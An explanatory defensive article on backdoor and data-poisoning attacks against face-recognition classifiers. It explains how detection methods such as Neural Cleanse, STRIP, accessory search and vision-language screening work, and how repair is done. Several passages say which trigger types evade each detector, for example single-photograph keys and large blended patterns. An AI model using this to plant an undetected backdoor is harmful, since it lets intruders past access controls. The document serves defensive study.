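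A company could let the enrolment camera add photographs to an employee's folder without further approval once someone has checked the employee's identity. A second person would have to compare the face with the name and approve any other addition. An attacker would then need a careless or dishonest colleague to approve either the five copies or the photographs of the 57 people in glasses.

The audit trail also makes counting more useful. Five new images may not stand out among 473, but they do if the trail shows that one person uploaded them all to the head of IT's folder on an afternoon when the head of IT had no enrolment appointment. If the company later discovers an attack, it can find everything that person added, remove it and retrain.

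Vassilev and colleagues recommend recording where data came from and using integrity attestation, which lets the owner check that nobody has changed a dataset since it was approved. Attestation would reveal photographs added between the review and the training run, but not those already in the dataset when the reviewer approved it. The owner should therefore check the faces before signing the dataset and verify the signature immediately before training.

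## Testing a trained model and its incoming images

A company that buys a trained classifier often gets no training data, so an assessor cannot count labels or compare the faces under each name. The assessor can test only the model and the images from its camera.

Clean accuracy does not reveal either kind of key, because ordinary test photographs do not activate the backdoor. Later experiments with pattern keys found differences in clean accuracy as small as those of 2017. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) planted a pattern in the same type of network and measured 97.50%, compared with 98.14% without it. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) planted 50 different patterns, one per network. Those networks averaged 98.34%, slightly higher than the 97.86% of a network without a backdoor.

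Inspecting the network's internal values is difficult too. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tracked how much information those values keep about the inputs during training. By their measure, a conspicuous pasted patch blended in better than many invisible patterns. Calculating the measure requires access to the training run and the poisoned samples, which a buyer does not have.

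### How often strangers pass without a backdoor

Any face-recognition system mistakes some strangers for employees, so a test result means little without a baseline. The usual baseline is the false match rate, which *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik and Hwang, 2026) describes as the success rate of a "zero-effort impostor", someone who shows an ordinary face without trying to resemble the victim.

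The false match rate applies to one comparison, so the risk grows with the number of names and attempts. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, a stranger who claims to be the head of IT passes about once in 10,000 attempts. If the system instead compares the stranger with all 1,283 people in a database, the chance of at least one match is about 12%, assuming the comparisons are independent. A closed-set classifier does not compare pairs of faces, so the assessor can instead show it photographs of outsiders and record how often it assigns each name with a confidence above the threshold.

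The significance of a hit depends on how many false matches the assessor should expect. Suppose the assessor suspects that one of 50 people on a supplier's data team made his own photograph a key, and tests one photograph of each person. If the assessor counts only matches with the head of IT, the expected number of false matches is 0.005, so a single hit deserves an investigation. If the assessor counts a match with any of the 1,283 names, about six false matches are likely, so a single hit is almost no evidence of a backdoor.

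Le Roux and colleagues found that glasses can make different people match even in an unpoisoned system. An assessor who uses glasses to test a model should therefore test a trusted model with the same glasses and compare the results.

Even a large difference from the false match rate does not prove poisoning. Paik and Hwang constructed faces that got into untampered systems up to 9.5 times as often as expected from the false match rate, within 30 attempts.

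### Why a pattern is easier to find than a photograph

A pattern key works on many faces, so an assessor can search for it by taking a set of ordinary photographs and looking for one change that makes the model give them all the same name. With access to the model's parameters, the assessor can calculate which pixel changes raise that name's score on all the photographs at once.

An input-instance key affects only one photograph and close variants of it, so other people's faces give a tester no starting point for finding it. Trying every possible image is infeasible, since even DeepID's small input has 7,755 numbers with 256 possible values each. A computer could calculate an image that the model classifies as the head of IT, but every model has such images for every person it recognizes, including genuine photographs. Finding one is therefore not suspicious, unlike finding a small sticker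 that makes the model classify everyone as the head of IT.

A negative result means different things for input-instance keys and pattern keys. If a search reliably finds opaque patterns up to a certain size, finding none is evidence that the model has no backdoor triggered by such a pattern. It is weaker evidence against backdoors whose patterns are fainter, larger, or effective only on certain people.

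A negative test for an input-instance key rules out only the photographs tested and images very close to them. If none of 10,000 randomly chosen faces triggers the backdoor, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such faces would. The model could still have a backdoor, because the attacker needs only one face that triggers it.

Testing the model on new photographs of people who had access to the training data is more informative than testing it on random faces. If the assessor takes the photographs with the door's own camera, in several poses and on different days, this tests whether those people can get in with their own faces. The test doesn't rule out a backdoor that responds only to the original picture, which an attacker could submit as a file or try to hold up to the camera, or one that admits an accomplice the assessor doesn't know about.

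### Reconstructing a pattern from the model

Neural Cleanse, the method of Wang and colleagues, searches for a pattern in four steps:

1. Choose a name t. Look for a pattern Δ and a mask m that change every photograph x into x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, so it acts as a blend ratio that can vary across the image.
2. Adjust Δ and m to minimise L(t, f(x′)) + λ · s over a set of clean photographs. L is the model's error when the desired answer is t, s is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how strongly the search favours a small mask. Vary λ so that more than 99% of the photographs still receive the name t.
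3. Repeat this for every name, which gives one mask size s for each.
4. Look for a name whose mask is abnormally small.

For the last step, they calculate an anomaly index:

index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the mask sizes from their median. The method flags a name if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. If the median size is 400 pixels and the MAD is 40, a name with a mask of 25 pixels has an index of 375 / 59.3, or about 6.3.

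If a 25-pixel sticker makes the classifier identify nearly everyone as the head of IT, the smallest change with that effect cannot be much larger than 25 pixels. The method relies on this bound, since making the classifier identify nearly everyone as someone else takes a larger change when there is no such shortcut.

The six models with backdoors that Wang and colleagues tested all had an index above 3, while the six matching clean models stayed below 2. One test used DeepID and 1,283 people from the same video collection as the 2017 experiments, with a white 5 × 5 square as the pattern. The search found a pattern in the right place with a mask size of 22.79, compared with 25 for the original. The full search took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, and a shortened version took 1.3 hours.

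In the DeepID test, the full search also flagged 23 names that the attack had not targeted. An index above 2 nominally means that a value is more than 95% likely to be an outlier. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 of 1,283 names would fall below the threshold by chance, but the clean model had none. The nominal probability is therefore a poor guide for a model with many names. An assessor should treat the flagged names as candidates and try their reconstructed patterns on new faces.

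### Which patterns the search can find

The method works best on pasted patterns. Wang and colleagues could detect white squares that covered up to 39% of a face image, more than ordinary glasses cover. On traffic signs, detection failed once the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. They explain that when a model has more labels, an input usually needs larger changes to be classified under an untampered label, so a large pattern can still be detected.

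The attacks in these tests were stronger than Chen and colleagues' attack with 57 samples. Poisoned images made up 10% to 20% of the training data, and the patterns worked on more than 97% of faces. The search requires a change that works on over 99% of photographs, so it may not find a small mask if the glasses fool the model only 90% of the time.

Neural Cleanse has even more difficulty with patterns blended over the whole image. DeepID's input has 2,585 pixels, so a cartoon at a blend ratio of 0.2 has a mask size of 517, about 20 times that of the small square. At 0.5 the size is 1,293, which is half the image and above the 39% limit. These sizes are only upper bounds, because the search may find a smaller pattern that also works. In two models whose original patterns had mask sizes of about 3,500, it found working patterns of 311 and 574. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, cite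 reports that large patterns such as the cartoon escape Neural Cleanse, but they did not run that comparison.

The reconstructed pattern may therefore differ from the one the attacker chose. In those two models, it differed in position and appearance. An owner can tell from it that the model is vulnerable, but it may not help an investigator recognise the glasses.

Multiple backdoors also weaken the comparison between names, because small masks no longer stand out once attackers have planted patterns for too many names. In the model with 1,283 people, detection worked with up to 375 affected names.

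### Why an input-instance key breaks the method

Wang and colleagues exclude single mislabelled faces from their definition of a backdoor. For example, they count a photograph of Barack Obama labelled "Bill Gates" as ordinary poisoning.

The bound explains why the method should miss such a key. Suppose the key is a stranger's photograph labelled with the name of the head of IT. The only universal change this backdoor guarantees is covering the whole image with the stranger's photograph, which takes a mask of 2,585 pixels. Covering the image with a real photograph of the head of IT would have the same effect in any model. The backdoor therefore gives the search no smaller mask to find, and the head of IT's name should not stand out from the others.

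A variant of Neural Cleanse searches every pair of names for patterns that work only on one person's photographs. With 1,283 people, this would take about 1,283 times as long as the original method's 5.2 hours, or about nine months on one graphics card. Wang and colleagues proposed a faster way to divide up the search but did not evaluate it in detail. The variant also needs photographs of the person who uses the backdoor, and the company's set has none of an outsider. If the person is an employee, the model may still label his ordinary photographs with his own name.

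### Searching with real accessories

A reconstructed pattern is often a cluster of pixels that doesn't look like anything a person could wear. Raj and colleagues added a second stage to identify which real object might produce the effect. For a given name, they first compute a raw pattern much as Neural Cleanse does, but favour patterns with few edges. They then compare it with pictures of 50 accessories, including sunglasses, hats, masks, bow ties and false moustaches. They place each accessory where it best matches the raw pattern and measure how many test faces the model then assigns the target label.

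The experiments used 500 poisoned images to plant each of the 50 single-object backdoors in DeepID networks. The search used accessories similar but not identical to the attacker's, such as a different model of red sunglasses.

| Search method | Networks where the best accessory worked on over 80% of faces | Attacker's type and colour among the five best candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92% | 74% |
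| First stage equivalent to Neural Cleanse | 86% | 66% |
| Trying accessories at many positions and sizes | 82% | 56% |

The first stage of Neural Cleanse thus remained useful for glasses and hats, although Wang and colleagues had tested it on simpler patterns. Adding 101 unrelated objects to the search lowered the full method's figure in the last column to 68%. That figure fell to 20% if the backdoor required two objects together, such as a hat and a bow tie.

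In these tests, the search was given the name the attacker had chosen. To find out whether a network has a backdoor, Raj and colleagues repeated the search for every name and flagged the network if any accessory worked on more than 80% of faces. They tested ten clean and ten poisoned networks and averaged ten repetitions of the experiment. The method caught 94% of the poisoned networks but also flagged half of the clean ones.

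They interpret the false alarms as accidental backdoors, which an owner would also want to know about. But a flag is weak evidence of tampering. If 1 in 100 supplied models had a planted backdoor, only about 2% of the flagged models would have one. A clean network has many chances to fail, because 50 accessories and 1,283 names make more than 64,000 combinations.

The method covers only accessories that resemble something in the collection. Raj and colleagues also pasted the accessories onto digital images, so the rates are little evidence of how the method would perform on photos of people wearing them. In the 2017 tests with real glasses, success rates for some wearers were well below 80%, and a backdoor that weak could fall below the threshold and go undetected. The search cannot find an input-instance key, because no accessory activates it.

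### Overlaying other images at run time

A run-time check examines each incoming image. STRIP, the method of Gao, Xu and colleagues, makes N copies of the image and blends a different ordinary photograph into each. Blending makes an ordinary face hard to recognise. But if the image carries a pattern that overrides everything else, the model should still give the copies the target label with high confidence.

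STRIP measures the model's uncertainty as an average entropy:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

Here yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to name i for the n-th blended copy. H is close to 0 when the model gives nearly all the probability to one name on every copy. If it gave equal probability to each of 1,283 names, H would be about 10.3. STRIP rejects an image when H is too low.

The formula averages the uncertainty within each answer, although Gao, Xu and colleagues describe the method as a check on whether the answer changes. A model that gave a different name for every copy, each time with full confidence, would therefore also score 0. In practice, blending usually makes a model unsure, so the two measures tend to agree.

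The owner sets the threshold using only clean images, for example so that STRIP rejects 1% of them. At that setting, STRIP missed 1.85% of handwritten digits that carried a small square. It missed none of the patterned images in four other tests on digits, objects and traffic signs. Each test used 2,000 clean and 2,000 patterned images.

STRIP also caught every image with a Hello Kitty cartoon blended over it at a ratio of 0.3. Neural Cleanse has trouble with this type of pattern. The margin was narrow, since the highest entropy with the cartoon was 0.0024 and the lowest without it was 0.0035. The check used ten blended copies and added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds.

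None of these images were faces, but *From Detection to Correction* lists STRIP as a face-specific method. It also says that STRIP works poorly against natural-looking patterns.

Whether STRIP detects an attack that uses glasses probably depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. If STRIP gives the incoming image and the added one equal weight, the glasses appear at half strength in the blended copies. If the glasses had a blend ratio of 0.2 in the poisoned samples and the attacker wears real ones, they are still 2.5 times as strong in the copies as in training. The model should then keep predicting the target label, and STRIP should reject the image. If the glasses were opaque in training, the copies show them at only half their training strength, so the predictions may vary and STRIP could miss the attack. Tests with fainter patterns are somewhat reassuring. Even with a blend ratio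 of 0.1 in both training and use, STRIP missed only 0.10% of patterned images while rejecting 0.5% of clean ones.

An input-instance key should pass the check. If two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 70 levels per value, blending them equally moves the image by 35 levels, about 12 times the typical size of the noise that Chen and colleagues added. This puts the blended copy far outside the variants on which they tested the backdoor. The model should become unsure, as it does with an ordinary face, so H should be normal. No experiment with STRIP has tested this prediction, but Gao, Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, which is that their check is unreliable when a pattern works only on images from certain classes.

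A face-recognition door system could defend against an input-instance key by asking for several new poses and requiring the model to give the same name each time. This should stop a backdoor that responds only to near-copies of one photograph, but it would not stop one that responds to the attacker's face in general.

### Asking vision-language models about the image

*From Detection to Correction* proposes screening incoming images as well as training data. Five commercial vision-language models from 2025 receive the image with instructions to look for stickers, unnatural make-up, digitally inserted accessories, noise and other suspicious additions. The system flags the image if at least three of the five models report one.

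| Dataset | Clean images | Poisoned images | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 90 | 10 | 100% | 5.56% |
| LFW (faces) | 83 | 17 | 100% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 90 | 10 | 100% | 2.22% |

All 27 poisoned face images were caught, but with so few images the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. The vote was not always better than its best member. GPT-4.1 made no errors on either face dataset, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged almost half of the clean PubFig images. Newer models may do better or worse, so an owner would have to repeat the test each time they changed models.

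The poisoned images contained make-up or computed alterations. Real reading glasses are harder to detect because nothing about them looks inserted. If the models ignored all normal glasses, an attacker's pair would pass, and if they flagged all glasses, every employee who wears them would be stopped at the door. A face used as an input-instance key has no added object to find. These are deductions, since the experiments included neither case. Sending every visitor's face to outside companies also raises privacy concerns and causes delays, as the paper acknowledges.

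The second part of the method changes flagged images until a classifier gives them their true label. It repeats the step

x ← x − α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

where y is the true label, f is a classifier trained only on clean data, and α is the step size. The gradient shows how to change each value in the image to reduce the error L. A limit keeps the total change to any value within a fixed range.

This procedure corrected every flagged poisoned image, but that does not show that it removed the pattern and nothing else. The largest pixel change in an image averaged about 57 of 255 levels on PubFig and 85 on LFW. An evasion attack also follows the gradient towards a chosen label, and when pixels can change this much, it can often produce almost any label.

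The method needs an image's true label, which a face-recognition system at a door is still trying to determine. If the system used the name a visitor claims, the correction could alter an intruder's photograph so that the classifier accepts it as the head of IT. The method also needs a classifier trained on clean data, although the paper claims the method needs no trusted training data. An owner who has such a classifier could use it to control entry instead.

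### Repairing a suspect model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of doing this, each with a single pass over a small set of clean images. One used the images unchanged, and the other added the reconstructed pattern to 20% of them but kept the correct labels, so that the model would learn to ignore the pattern. The table shows the success rate of the attacker's original pattern.

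| Model | Before repair | Clean images only | With the reconstructed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepID, 1,283 people | 97.20% | 95.10% | 6.70% |
| VGG-Face, adapted to 65 people | 97.03% | 93.30% | 6.09% |
| Trojan Square, 2,622 people | 99.90% | 10.91% | 3.70% |
| Trojan Watermark, 2,622 people | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The two Trojan models came from a different attack, in which the attacker retrains a finished network to link a computed pattern to particular internal units. Fine-tuning on clean images alone largely removed that backdoor, but it barely affected the backdoors in the first two rows, which, like those of Chen and colleagues, came from poisoned training data. A supplier's assurance that it has fine-tuned a model on clean photographs therefore offers little protection.

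Repair with the reconstructed pattern worked much better, and DeepID's clean accuracy rose slightly, to 97.90%. But DeepID still assigned the target label to 6.70% of faces with the pattern.

Pruning switches off the internal units that respond most strongly to the reconstructed pattern. Its effect depends on the layer. In DeepID's second-to-last layer, which has only 160 units, pruning reduced the attack's success rate to 1.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. In the last convolutional layer, it reduced the success rate to below 1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points. On Trojan Square, the reconstructed pattern activated different units from the original pattern, which still worked 87.3% of the time after 30% of the units were pruned.

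Both of the more effective repairs need a reconstructed pattern, which a search cannot provide for an input-instance key. The owner can still fine-tune the model on clean images, but those images do not include the key, so training on them does not directly correct its false label. Fine-tuning may or may not change the parameters enough to remove that label indirectly. Wang and colleagues measured repair only on patterns, so their figures should not be applied to a single photograph. The owner could not easily check whether the repair worked, because measuring the attack's success rate requires the photograph.

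If the assessor suspects a particular employee, fine-tuning on many new photographs of that employee, labeled with the correct name, might help. Retraining from scratch on checked data is more dependable because it does not require anyone to know the key.

A simpler option is available when only the last layer was trained on poisoned data, as in the VGG-Face model of 2017. The assessor can compare every weight in the earlier layers with the trusted public version. If they are identical, the owner can discard the last layer and train a new one on photographs that the company has taken and checked itself. This removes everything the model learned from the poisoned samples, whichever kind of key the attacker used.
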